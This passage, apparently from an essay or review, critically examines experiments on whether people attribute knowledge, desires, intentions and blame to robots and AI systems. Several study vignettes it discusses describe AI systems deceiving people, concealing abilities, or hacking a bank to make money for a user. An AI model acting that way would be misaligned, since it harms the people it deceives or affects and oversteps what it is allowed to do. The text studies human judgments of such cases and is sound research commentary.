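Although the overall averages were similar, the four positive behaviours seemed more intentional in the woman than in the robot (5.40 against 5.00). Thellman and colleagues report in their results that three of the four negative behaviours seemed less intentional in the robot, but they write the opposite in their discussion. The discussion is almost certainly right, because the overall averages imply a mean for the negative behaviours of about 2.9 for the woman and 3.3 for the robot. Students also found a conscious goal a more plausible cause when the robot broke the glass (2.5 against 1.6) or burnt the cake (2.3 against 1.4) than when the woman did.

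Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may see robots as more malevolent than humans. A simpler explanation is that some students were unsure how to answer. That would explain why the robot's intentionality ratings were closer to the middle of the scale than the human's, for both good and bad behaviour.

Individual students disagreed a good deal about the robot. Thellman and colleagues report agreement of 0.99 about the woman's intentionality and 0.97 about the robot's, where 1 is perfect, and conclude that students were highly confident about both. But these figures describe the reliability of an average over more than forty people, which tends to be high. Converted into agreement between one student and another, they come to roughly 0.7 for the woman and 0.4 for the robot. For control, the same conversion gives about 0.4 for the woman and 0.15 for the robot.

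The students also rated seven possible causes of each behaviour, including a conscious goal, an uncontrollable event, a temporary state and a disposition. About 80% of the comparisons between the woman and the robot showed no significant difference. Nine of the twelve significant differences concerned goals or dispositions. Students considered a disposition a less plausible cause for the robot for five of the eight behaviours, but the Swedish word in the questionnaire can also mean "personality trait", so they may simply have been reluctant to say a robot had a personality.

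A more serious problem is that some captions give away the answer. "Ellis lies" implies that Ellis means to deceive someone, and "Ellis is happy" says that Ellis has a feeling. A student who rates the lie as intentional may be reporting only what the word "lie" means. The experiment shows that people can readily apply psychological words to a robot in a captioned picture, but it is weaker evidence that they would choose those words for a robot in front of them.

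### Explanations in people's own words

Researchers can avoid this problem by letting people write their own explanations and then classifying them, as de Graaf and Malle (2019) did in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*. Thellman and de Graaf outline the scheme behind such work in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*. The scheme comes from Malle's research on how people explain human behaviour. Coders first decide whether an explanation gives the agent's reasons or mere causes. If it gives a reason, they record whether the reason is a belief or a desire, and whether the speaker used an explicit mental verb.

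Someone asked why a robot vacuum cleaner went to the kitchen could give a desire by saying "it wanted to recharge" or just "to recharge." They could give a belief by saying "it thought the dock was there" or just "the dock is there." Only the first answer in each pair has a mental verb. The dock's location explains the robot's movement only if the robot has somehow registered it, so a speaker can treat the robot as having a belief even without a mental verb, as in "the dock is there," which sounds like a plain statement about the kitchen.

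Thellman and de Graaf conclude from this work and the kitchen study that people spontaneously explain robots with the same tools they use for humans. De Graaf and Malle's study better supports the claim that people do this spontaneously, because the students in the kitchen study only rated explanations that someone else had written.

*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) examines the explanations people expect for a robot's behaviour. Most explanations that treated the robot as humanlike mentioned perception, desire or thinking. Very few mentioned feeling or choice, and only two explicitly mentioned something else the robot could have done. This pattern held whatever the robot looked like.

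Choice is close to intention, because both involve settling on one option after considering others. People may leave choice out of their explanations of what robots do because a decision explains an action less well than a desire does, for robots as for people. The omission therefore doesn't show that people think robots want things but do not choose. Only a comparison with explanations of human behaviour could show whether people treat robots differently.

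The coding scheme has the same limitation, because it detects intentions only indirectly, through people's tendency to give an agent's reasons when they regard the action as intentional. It does identify desires directly, since they are one of the two main kinds of reason.

### Choosing between two descriptions

Marchesi and colleagues (2019) developed Instance, a test in which people choose between psychological and mechanical descriptions of a robot's behaviour. It is now widely used in research on robots, and *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) describes it in detail. The test has 34 scenarios, each a sequence of three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub. Beneath the photographs is a slider with a "mentalistic" description at one end and a "mechanistic" one at the other. In one scenario, iCub is playing cards and leans towards its opponent's hand while the opponent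 is looking away. The descriptions are "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment". Answers range from 0 (fully mechanistic) to 100 (fully mentalistic), and a person's score is the average of their answers.

A person may score near 50 because they are undecided about every scenario, or because they are certain that iCub was trying to cheat in one scenario and equally certain that it was just following its program in another.

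Datteri makes a more fundamental objection. In another scenario, a girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her. The mentalistic description is that iCub "understood that the girl wants the ball", and the mechanistic one is that it "tracked the girl's hand movements". But to track a hand, a robot needs some internal representation of where it is, so someone who chooses the mechanistic description may still be crediting iCub with states that are about something. Someone who chooses the mentalistic description may also think that iCub's understanding is mechanical. These objections seem right, but "tracked" still commits a speaker to much less than "understood". The test probably measures a preference for richer psychological descriptions, though not a clean division between minds and machines.

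People's answers also depend on which alternatives the researcher offers. *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019) cites an experiment by Fiala and colleagues in which people could say that a robot either "knew" or "identified" the location of a box. Most people preferred descriptions without mental states. As with judgments of side effects, someone who agrees that a robot knew where the box was may just have had no better word available.

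### Which mental states people attribute

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) found that people credit robots with capacities for agency, such as memory, planning and thought, but not with experiences such as fear, pain and pleasure. Sytsma and Machery (2010) disputed this division. They found that people were willing to say that a robot sees red or smells a banana, which are experiences, but not that it feels pain or anger. They concluded that people deny robots only states that feel good or bad. Buckwalter and Phelan (2013) found that which states people attribute to a robot also depends on what the robot is for.

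The available figures for chatbots resemble those of Gray and colleagues. In the study of trust in large language models, traits such as knowing and deciding scored much higher on average than traits such as happiness and hope.

Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 studies and found that people tend to attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans. Social interaction appears to affect this ordering. Chatbots are hard to place in the ordering because they have no body but converse far better than most robots. The review appeared a few months before ChatGPT, so it cannot show where people would place such chatbots.

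People sometimes go further and credit a robot with beliefs about what someone else is thinking. In an online experiment by Thellman and de Graaf, 155 people watched a video of a person trying to trick a Pepper robot by moving a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while the robot was looking away. Nineteen percent of the viewers attributed Pepper's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it. To hold that belief, Pepper would have to understand what the person intended. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots probably lack this understanding, so these viewers expected more of Pepper than it could do.

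The roughly thirty viewers who thought Pepper knew about the trick were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation over how to divide resources. They may have taken an unfair offer as revenge, but the experiment does not show that their belief caused the refusals. The experimenters did not control who held the belief, and the viewers who held it may have been more suspicious people in general. In *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024) note that researchers have paid little attention to attributions of this kind.

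### How the presentation of a machine affects people's answers

People can respond differently to the same machine depending on what they are told about it. In an experiment by Wiese and colleagues that Datteri describes, people had to tell apart two stimuli that could appear to the left or right of a robot's face. Some were told that a human controlled the robot, and others that an algorithm did. The robot's gaze directed people's attention more strongly when they thought a human controlled it.

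Researchers usually take this to show that people follow a gaze more readily when they see the robot as an intentional system. But participants who believe that a person is moving the robot's eyes could simply attribute the intention to that person, just as we attribute a glove puppet's movements to the puppeteer's intentions. The experiment shows that people's beliefs about a machine affect their attention, but not that they attributed a mind to the machine.

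People's estimates of what a robot knows depend on its apparent gender and the country they think it comes from, according to work that Thellman and Ziemke review. A machine's behaviour also makes a difference. Terada and colleagues explained Dennett's three stances to people and asked which one they preferred for a motorised wheelchair. People were more likely to choose the intentional stance when the wheelchair reacted to events than when it moved in a fixed rhythm.

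A machine can also influence people by describing itself. A chatbot may write that it wanted to help or decided to stop, and a user who later says that it "decided to stop" could be repeating its words. Robots may come to do the same. Thellman and de Graaf recommend that robots explain their actions in terms of beliefs and desires, because people understand such explanations easily. They add that a robot should give reasons only for what it did intentionally and causes for accidents, and that people do not want a list of every goal it considered. The advice is sensible if the aim is to make robots predictable, but it may also encourage the kind of overestimate that some of Pepper's viewers made. It would also make users' explanations less useful as evidence of what they themselves think.

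### Saying that a robot wants something and believing it

The owner of a robot lawnmower may well say that it wants to avoid the trees and yet deny that it has a mind. Thellman and Ziemke see no conflict in this, because they separate which mental states people attribute to robots from whether people think robots have minds. They think a person can attribute a desire to a lawnmower without taking a position on whether the desire is real, much as viewers do with cartoon characters. They also know of no evidence that taking a position on that affects how well people predict behaviour.

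Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, disagrees. He points out that researchers seldom define "attribute", and proposes that to attribute a state to a robot is to believe that the robot has it. Attributing a desire is different from saying that the robot has one, because a person can do the first silently and the second without meaning it. People can speak figuratively, but it is hard to see what it would mean to believe something figuratively. So on Datteri's definition, anyone who attributes a desire to the lawnmower is committed to the desire being real.

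Datteri thinks many people who talk this way about robots are not attributing mental states to them. He distinguishes several attitudes that could lie behind the same sentence, and they are easy to apply to the lawnmower.

| Attitude | What the owner could mean by "It wants to avoid the trees" |
|---|---|
| Realism | The lawnmower really has this desire. |
| Reductionism | It has no desires, but it is in some electronic or computational state that makes the sentence a reasonable thing to say. |
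| Fictionalism | It has this desire in a story, such as a game she is playing with her child. |
| Instrumentalism | She is assuming a desire in order to predict where it will go, whether or not she believes in it. |

An owner may also have no beliefs either way about the lawnmower's mind. Datteri calls this agnosticism. An agnostic can still be an instrumentalist. Unlike the other attitudes in the table, instrumentalism is a decision rather than a belief, like accepting a premise for the sake of argument. It is close to what Dennett had in mind, and Datteri concludes that an agnostic instrumentalist attributes nothing to the robot.

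Part of this dispute is about what "attributing" means. People can attribute desires that they don't believe in if saying counts as attributing, but not if attributing means believing. Datteri accepts that his conclusion depends on his definition and invites others to offer a better one.

There is also the factual question of whether realists and instrumentalists treat machines differently. They may predict the lawnmower's path equally well, since both expect it to steer round the trees, but they are less likely to feel the same about leaving it out in the rain. Datteri expects a person's attitude to affect how humanlike a robot seems to them and how they judge its actions morally. This is plausible, but he offers it as a hypothesis and reports no data.

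Existing studies do little to distinguish these attitudes. A student who rated the robot Ellis's mopping as intentional could have held any of them, and so could someone who agreed that iCub was trying to cheat. Asking people whether a robot has a mind does not solve the problem. Thellman and Ziemke cite work by Fussell and colleagues showing that people may describe a robot in psychological terms and then, when asked directly, deny that it has a mind. These people may have been speaking loosely at first, or they may have had an unreflective belief that they gave up once they thought about it.

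Behaviour with something at stake, such as turning down unfair offers from the robot Pepper, seems like better evidence of what people believe. It is not decisive, though, because an instrumentalist also acts on what she assumes. A chess player who assumes that a computer wants her queen will move the queen to safety, even if she doesn't believe that the computer wants anything.

### Expecting a robot to be sensible

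Dennett's intentional stance also involves assuming that a system is rational. Datteri complains that researchers who claim to study the stance have looked almost entirely at whether people attribute mental states and have neglected whether they attribute rationality. People can do the first without the second. Suppose someone thinks that a vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and that it believes its dock is in the kitchen. She can't predict where it will go from this alone, because she also needs to assume some link between these states and its movements. She might assume that it will do whatever is most sensible, or only that it follows a fixed rule, such as turning towards whichever room it believes the dock is in.

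Both assumptions lead her to expect the robot in the kitchen, but they lead to different predictions if somebody has left a bin in front of the dock. A sensible robot would go round the bin or look for another dock, whereas a robot that only follows the rule might keep bumping into the bin. The difference matters more with a self-driving car. A pedestrian may be sure that the car wants to avoid hitting her and still doubt that it will act sensibly when she steps into the road.

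People can also see a system as rational without thinking it has a mind. The psychologist John Anderson developed a method called rational analysis, which predicts what a system will do by working out the best response to its environment, given its goal and its limited computing power. In this sense, a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at a steady temperature without desiring anything.

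Datteri's complaint is fair about predictions, which few of these studies asked for, but it seems less damaging to studies of explanation. A person who says that iCub leaned over to see its opponent's cards has already treated leaning as a sensible way to see them, because the explanation would not work otherwise. It remains unclear how far this assumption extends, and whether the same person would expect iCub to try another trick if the opponent covered the cards.

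Datteri suggests adapting tasks used with infants to test whether people see robots as rational. Gergely and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed 12-month-olds a ball that took a curved path to its destination. One group saw the ball go round an obstacle. For the other group, the obstacle was behind the ball, so the detour was unnecessary. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants in the first group were more surprised when the ball took the familiar curved path than when it took a new, straight one. They apparently expected it to take the shortest available route. However, taking the shortest route is only a small part of being rational, and Dennett himself declined to define rationality.

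### How far the methods can be trusted

In their review, Thellman and colleagues found conflicting results, which they attribute to different kinds of evidence, including what people report and how their bodies and brains respond. In the kitchen study, for example, students gave a robot and a human similar ratings. But in a brain-imaging study by Chaminade and colleagues (2012), people played rock, paper, scissors against a human, a humanoid robot that supposedly had a strategy, and an opponent that played at random. Two brain areas associated with thinking about other minds responded only to the human. Later studies have partly revised this result.

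These findings may not contradict each other. The questionnaire asked students to interpret a robot psychologically, while players in the scanner could just try to win. An opponent's beliefs and desires also explain little about how they play rock, paper, scissors. It is therefore risky to treat either result as showing whether people "really" attribute minds to robots.

The questionnaires vary widely. Galvez and Hanono (2024) looked for valid and reliable self-report measures of whether people attribute mental states to humanoid robots. Only 11 of the 501 papers they reviewed qualified, and they found no standard instrument. Most of the qualifying measures treat attributing mental states as one part of something broader. Two studies that appear to disagree about robot minds may therefore have measured different things.

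Thellman and Ziemke prefer to test people's predictions. In a false-belief task, an agent sees an object in one place, someone moves it while the agent is away, and a participant predicts where the agent will look for it. To answer correctly, the participant must consider where the agent believes the object is rather than where it actually is. With robots, the participant must also work out what the robot can perceive, because one robot might detect objects through a wall and another might be unable to see through glass. This test is better than a questionnaire at showing that people use mental states to predict behaviour. It does not show whether people think those states are real, and it covers beliefs rather than desires or intentions.

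### Whether people distinguish a robot's intentions from its desires

None of these studies cleanly separates intention from desire. Participants in the kitchen study were asked whether behaviour was "desirable", but this meant whether it was a good thing, not whether Ellis wanted anything. The study's "conscious goal" could be either a desire or an intention. In the Instance test, "iCub likes round objects" describes a preference, which is closer to a desire, while "iCub was trying to cheat" suggests an intention. Both answers raise the same score, so a high score does not show whether people attributed desires or intentions.

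In the explanations that people expected for robots, desire was common and choice was rare. In the ratings of language models, however, deciding was in the group of traits with high average ratings, while hope, which Malle and Knobe count as a form of desire, was in the group with low ones. This contrast is probably an artifact of measurement rather than a real difference in how people see robots and chatbots. Hope may have been in the low group because it involves feeling, and the averages do not give separate ratings for hoping and deciding.

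Malle and Knobe's missing-verb sentences offer a better test. Researchers could describe a hospital robot that "___ to take the insulin to the third ward" and vary how committed it appears. In one version, the robot has already loaded the insulin and turned down another delivery. In the other, it is still comparing routes. If people choose "intends" or "plans" much more often in the first version, they are applying the ordinary distinction to robots. If they choose "wants" equally often in both, then when they say what a robot intends, they may mean little more than what it is trying to achieve. Adding a human courier who does the same things would show whether any difference is specific to machines.

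## Experiments on mental states and blame

Explaining a robot's behaviour by its desires commits a speaker to little, but blaming the robot seems to commit them to more, because people usually blame someone for what that person knew or wanted. Philosophers and psychologists have therefore run vignette experiments, in which people read short stories that differ in one or a few details and then give ratings. These experiments show fairly clearly that many people will blame a robot in a story, but it is less clear that they attribute a guilty mind to it as they would to a human being.

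### A robot that pollutes the groundwater

Stuart and Kneer had 513 Americans read about Jarvis, who manages the potato fields of a farming company called Shill & Co. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser to increase the yield, and it pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee in some versions, a subcontracting company in others and a robot with artificial intelligence in the rest. About half of the participants read that Jarvis knew about the pollution, and the others read that Jarvis did not. In some versions a dry season followed and many people fell seriously ill, while in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. They also rated how far they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, and that he wanted to.

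Knowledge had by far the largest effect on the moral ratings. Setting aside the effects of the other factors, it accounted for 19% of the variation in wrongness and 22% of the variation in blame. Participants considered the action about equally wrong whichever agent performed it. They blamed the human and the company about equally and the robot somewhat less, but the type of agent accounted for only 4% of the variation in blame.

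Participants agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution when they had read that he did, and disagreed when they had read that he did not. Average agreement that Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater was below the midpoint for the human, the company and the robot, though it was higher when Jarvis knew. Ratings of knowledge and desire did not differ significantly between the three agents. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people blame the agents to similar degrees because they attribute similar mental states to them.

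Participants read a randomly assigned version of the story, so the sentence about knowledge must have caused the difference in blame. But they had just read "Jarvis knows this", so those who agreed that the robot knew may have been repeating the story. The experiment shows what people conclude once they accept that a robot knows something, but it provides little evidence about when they would accept that a real robot does.

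Participants also read that the robot "can make its own decisions", but read nothing similar about the employee or the subcontractor. The phrase suggests both that the robot is free from control and that it has a mind that decides. The wording in Stuart and Kneer's appendix, "can take his own decisions", is even more humanlike. No question concerned Shill & Co. or the robot's makers, so participants who felt that someone should answer for the sick villagers could blame only Jarvis.

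The averages may also hide a split between participants. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) describes earlier work in which about 30% of participants rejected the whole idea of an artificial moral agent. If 30% of people gave a robot the lowest blame rating, 1, for this reason, and the others gave it 5, as they would a human, the average would be 3.8. Mild leniency from everyone could produce the same average. Stuart and Kneer report only averages, so "somewhat less blame" could describe either pattern.

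### Whether people mean it

Stuart and Kneer suspect that blaming robots is a mistake. Their slippery slope hypothesis is that people who take the intentional stance towards a machine may slide into treating it as a moral agent.

It comes in two versions. On the moderate version, taking the stance leads people quickly and automatically to talk as if the robot has mental states, but they do not really believe this and would take it back if they thought about it. On the strong version, people consciously credit the robot with real knowledge and desires, and would stand by this.

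To test the moderate version against the strong one, Stuart and Kneer showed participants the story again and asked them to rate four statements: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in scare quotes), that he had information that he would, and that he was aware that he would. If the moderate version is right, people should prefer the more cautious wordings for the robot, but the wording made little difference for any agent. Ratings of "knew" with and without scare quotes correlated at 0.97. Stuart and Kneer take this to support the strong version.

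However, the scare quotes are a poor test. They normally imply that someone did not really know, so participants should have rejected that statement about the employee, who did know. There is no sign that they did, and most probably ignored the quotation marks. "Had information" is a better test, since a sceptic about robot minds could accept it and reject "knew". But participants had already rated "knew" on the previous screen, and may have tried to keep their answers consistent. They also rated each statement separately, so someone who meant all four loosely could agree with all four. In Datteri's terms, a fictionalist and a realist would give the same answers.

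The data therefore suggest that people do not correct themselves as soon as they see a more careful wording. They do not show what people would say after reflection, which is what the two hypotheses disagree about. People may also regard some robots as marginal moral agents, much as they regard children, in which case they would not be making a mistake. Stuart and Kneer mention this possibility but do not test it.

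### When a robot seems reckless

In a follow-up, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) varied the robot's abilities. All 347 participants read that the robot, Jarvis, was aware of a 20% chance that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater and used it anyway. The simplest version of Jarvis had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. A more advanced version also had the concepts of pollution and human health, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people think and feel (theory of mind). The most advanced version also had something like emotions, such as "distress", which it learned by association with a low battery.

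Participants rated whether the robot knew that it was putting people's health at risk. Kneer and Stuart treat this as a measure of recklessness, which means knowingly running a substantial risk. The robot's abilities accounted for 35% of the variation in these ratings and 13% of the variation in blame. The simplest robot scored lower on both measures than the other two, which did not differ significantly, so adding emotions apparently made no difference.

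Kneer and Stuart conclude that a robot needs theory of mind before people will blame it. That goes beyond the data, because the second robot also gained language and the concepts of pollution and health. The description of the simplest robot is also contradictory, since the robot has no concept of pollution yet is aware of a 20% chance of it. Participants may have resolved this by deciding that the robot did not really know about the risk. The experiment does show that blame depends on what people think a robot can understand.

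The robot's abilities had no significant effect on how wrong its action seemed. With human agents, too, people can call an action wrong but assign little blame, although Kneer and Stuart find this combination curious. Scheutz and Malle measure blame separately from wrongness because someone caught in a moral dilemma may act wrongly without deserving blame. In their review *Mental states* (2026), Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues likewise conclude that mental states affect judgments of wrongness, blame and punishment to different degrees.

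In the first fertiliser experiment, though, knowledge affected wrongness ratings almost as much as blame ratings. The wording may explain the difference. Participants in the second experiment rated whether "it was wrong for Jarvis to use the new fertilizer", and someone could agree with that simply because they thought using it was a bad idea.

Kneer and Stuart also asked about Shill & Co. Participants considered the company more reckless, and its decision more wrong, when it put the simplest robot in charge of the fields. They also tended to blame the company more, but this effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). Kneer and Stuart infer that a more sophisticated robot takes over some of its owner's blame.

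This is a serious concern if it is right, but the result has a simpler explanation. A company that leaves fertiliser to a robot with no concept of human health is managing badly, and it deserves more blame for that whether or not anyone blames the robot. To show a transfer of blame, a study would have to hold the robot's abilities constant and find that people who blamed the robot more blamed the company less.

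### Less blame after worse harm

People often blame a person more when a risk turns out badly. In Stuart and Kneer's experiment, this happened with the employee and the company only if they had not known about the pollution. But participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect.

The drop was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not quite significant when it did not (p = 0.078), with roughly ninety people in each comparison. But the two comparisons had different participants and both showed a drop, and combining them gives a p-value of about 0.01. There is stronger evidence that the outcome affected blame differently for different agents (p < 0.001).

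Stuart and Kneer suggest that when people are hurt, participants want to hold a human responsible, so they play down the robot's guilt and keep looking for one. If nobody is hurt, they can blame the robot freely. This would be reassuring, because it would make robots less useful as scapegoats in the cases that matter most. Stuart and Kneer also propose that participants blame the robot less after it does harm because they attribute less knowledge to it. The support for this is weak, because the effect of the outcome on knowledge ratings did not differ significantly between agents (p = 0.10).

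Stuart and Kneer cite Swiderska and Küster's *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, which found that people attribute less of a mind to robots that behave malevolently than to benevolent ones. This doesn't seem to explain the drop in blame. The fertiliser robot does the same thing in both versions and only the weather differs, so it is hard to see why people would consider it more malevolent in one of them.

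The follow-up experiment gives reason to be cautious about this effect. It also varied whether people fell ill, and all of its participants judged a robot, compared with 181 in the first experiment, but the outcome had no significant effect on how much they blamed the robot (p = 0.42). Perhaps participants had no need to blame the robot less because they could now blame Shill & Co. directly. The original effect may also be small or have arisen by chance. Stuart and Kneer worry that if people blame an AI system less for causing more harm, a system trained on human feedback could learn to prefer riskier situations. That would follow only if the effect appears in more than one experiment.

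### A receptionist who lies

In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) asked about intention directly. The 333 participants read about a hotel receptionist called Ken, who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want visitors, so he says she is not in the hotel. She is in her office in one version, but in the other she has just gone out, so Ken's statement happens to be true.

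When the statement was false, 92% of participants said Ken lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the human lied and 64% said the robot did, but the difference was not significant. Participants also blamed the human and the robot about equally.

Kneer then asked participants whether Ken intended to deceive the guest. Converted into percentages, the regression results show rates of attributed intention of 83% for the human and 85% for the robot when the statement was false, but 97% and 78% when it was accidentally true. Kneer concludes that people attribute such intentions to robots and humans equally. The results for false statements are consistent with this, but the gap of 19 percentage points for true ones is large and highly significant. Some participants may have thought that a robot giving correct information was working properly, whatever it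 was trying to do.

This experiment is better evidence of mental state attribution than the fertiliser studies, because participants had to infer Ken's intention from what he believed and said. But they also read that the robot "can take its own decision". Ken answers at once, so the story contains no deliberation and no sign that he has settled on a plan. A participant who says Ken intended to deceive the guest may mean only that he did it on purpose.

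People do not accept every such claim about machines. Kneer mentions an experiment he ran with Mikalonytė in which participants would call an AI system's painting art but would not say that the system wanted to make a painting or made one intentionally. People may attribute intentions more readily when they disapprove of what a machine does, as in the chairman experiment. Another possible explanation is that making art seems to require more than giving a false answer.

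A later study, described in Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, asked 498 people to judge a robot that lied, one that concealed an ability or internal state, and one that seemed to have an ability it lacked. Participants considered the concealment the most deceptive and approved of it least. The researchers also asked whether anyone else was involved in the deception, whereas Kneer's study did not let participants blame the hotel or the robot's makers. This question matters because a robot's hidden abilities are normally the work of a designer.

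### The reasons people give for blaming a robot

In 2016, Voiklis and colleagues asked people to justify their judgments of humans and robots in their own words, which can reveal reasons for blame that ratings alone do not show. According to Stuart and Kneer, participants who assigned a lot of blame cited the agent's thoughts, intentions and capacity to choose, whether the agent was a human or a robot. When they explained why an action was wrong, they cited its consequences and what is forbidden.

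People's justifications are some of the best evidence that they apply the same concepts to humans and robots, because they chose the words themselves. People may invent a justification after reaching a verdict, but they evidently still think it makes sense to say about a robot.

People can apply the same concepts to humans and robots and still judge them differently. Malle and Scheutz used a story about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards a fifth. Earlier studies had found that people blame a human more for diverting the train and a robot more for leaving it alone. Malle and Scheutz added drawings of the agent, and this difference appeared only when the robot looked mechanical. People judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a human, even though the robots had identical descriptions.

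Driving experiments also have conflicting results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) mentions one, by Awad and colleagues, in which people blamed an automated driver less than its human partner when both made mistakes. In another, by Franklin and colleagues, people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. A single answer to whether people judge machines more harshly seems unlikely to fit all of these results.

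### Perceived minds and scapegoats

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested whether people who think an AI has a mind blame it more and blame others less. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about incidents based on real ones, such as a photo application that labelled a man's African American friends as gorillas. They rated the AI's ability to do things such as plan and feel emotions, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale was associated with assigning about 4 percentage points more responsibility to the AI and 3 fewer to the company.

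This was only a correlation, so Joo next varied how humanlike the AI seemed. Some of the 163 participants read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and *Star Wars*, while others read about an unnamed program. Those who read about Tay rated the AI about 0.7 points more at fault on a seven-point scale, but they did not rate anyone else significantly less at fault.

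In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a small child. When the AI was named Tony and described as liking to play the guitar and able to make "intentional decisions", participants assigned more responsibility to it and less to the company. Both results were only just significant (p = 0.04 and 0.045) in the one-tailed tests Joo used, which count only differences in the expected direction. Ordinary two-tailed tests would give about 0.09 for each. A one-tailed test is especially hard to justify for the company, since Joo had not predicted which of the other parties would be assigned less responsibility.

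The response format is also a problem. In the first and third studies, participants' responsibility ratings had to add up to 100%, so giving the AI a larger share meant giving somebody else a smaller one. Only the second study let participants blame the AI more without blaming anyone else less, and they did so. Joo acknowledges that the results depend on how one measures blame. Given this and Kneer and Stuart's borderline result for Shill & Co., scapegoating is a plausible risk, but there is little firm evidence for it.

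The finding that perceived minds increase blame is more secure, because it appeared with both kinds of measure. Still, participants saw little mind in these systems, with average ratings of 3.0 out of 7 for Tony and 2.1 for the plain version, and they consistently held the AI less responsible than the human parties. Joo's work also casts doubt on the fertiliser studies. Stuart and Kneer named their robot, and their appendix refers to it as "he". If such details raise blame, they may account for some of the similarity between the robot and the employee.

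### Intentions and side effects

Participants in both fertiliser experiments answered questions about knowledge, and those in the first also answered questions about desire. Neither experiment included a question about intention as people ordinarily distinguish it from desire. Jarvis uses the fertiliser on purpose in every version, but no question was about whether he had committed himself to using it or would have reconsidered. The similar ratings for robots and humans are therefore evidence about how people attribute knowledge and desire, but not about how they attribute intention.

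The first experiment also came close to testing the side-effect effect. Like the company chairman, Jarvis pursues a gain while knowing that doing so will cause pollution. But Stuart and Kneer did not ask whether Jarvis polluted the groundwater intentionally, and they included no version with a beneficial side effect for comparison. A follow-up could add a version in which the fertiliser cleans the groundwater, and ask participants whether Jarvis cleaned or polluted it "intentionally" and whether that was his "intention". If people say the robot polluted intentionally as often as they say it of the employee, the effect extends to machines.

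Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, did ask how intentional a machine's action was. They gave 625 British participants nine stories about Alice, who was either a human or a machine. In one, Alice swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian. In another, she plagiarises song lyrics. Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each action was, and Zhang and colleagues then estimated how wrongness (W) depended on harm (H) and intention (I), with H and I running from 0 to 1:

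H: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

Machine: W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

For an action with a harm rating of 0.8, the equations give these values:

| Agent | Wholly unintentional | Wholly intentional |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Machine | 0.47 | 0.81 |

Intention therefore matters for both humans and machines, but less for machines, and people judge a machine more harshly than a human for an accident. Perceived intention may not cause these judgments. In the chairman experiment, people seemed to call an act intentional partly because it was bad, and the same could be happening here.

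Some descriptions portrayed the machine as better able to plan and act (agency), or better able to feel. Zhang and colleagues conclude that greater agency, but not greater feeling, makes people judge machines more as they judge humans, with less weight on harm and more on intention. The finding about harm is fairly secure for acts that seem mostly unintentional. The finding about intention depends on a simplified equation that omits a term for how agency changes the effect of intention. That term is significant in the version of the model that adjusts for differences between participants, and including it reverses the finding at typical levels of harm.

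### Robots in the room and AI agents

People may treat a robot in front of them differently from one in a story. In online experiments by de Kort and IJsselsteijn (2021), people watched a robot admit to wrongdoing, and some seemed willing to punish it, apparently because it lacked emotions. In the laboratory, participants were unwilling to blame or punish the robot. This suggests online studies overstate how readily people blame robots, although a robot's confession may also make people more lenient.

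In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) had 48 people in Japan play a game for money with a human, a robot and a computer in turn. All three partners followed the same random pattern, which ensured that participants earned less than they expected. Participants held the three about equally responsible. However, those who saw the robot as better able to plan and act were less inclined to think that it had caused the poor result. This is unexpected given the vignette experiments. The reason may be that a vignette makes it obvious who did what, whereas in the game either player could be at fault, and a capable partner seems less likely to be. Participants who thought that the robot could feel held it more responsible. Neither pattern appeared with the computer. The sample was small, and these findings are only correlations.

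Most of this work predates modern AI agents. Joo's data, for example, come from early 2022. The bank-hacking experiment by Carro and Lagnado is closer to current systems. In their first study, 50 people judged both the AI and the user who had asked it to make money. They blamed the AI much more (78 against 45 on average) and saw it as more of a cause (80 against 42). No version had a human hacker in the AI's place, so the study does not replicate the fertiliser findings with a newer kind of machine. Because the AI did the hacking and the user did not, a human accomplice might well have received just as much blame. When participants explained their answers, 20% mentioned the AI's autonomy and 6% mentioned its capability.

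## Experiments that vary who is in control

### What people mean by acting freely

Some participants justified blaming the AI for the bank hack by saying it had acted on its own. People evidently care who was in control as well as what an agent knew or wanted, but what they mean by control is less obvious. In 2010 the psychologists Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle asked people what it means to have free will. According to Monroe's blog post for In-Mind, *Free will without metaphysics*, people mentioned making choices, acting on one's desires and being reasonably free of coercion. They did not mention souls or exceptions to the laws of physics, although several scholars had assumed that the ordinary concept depends on them.

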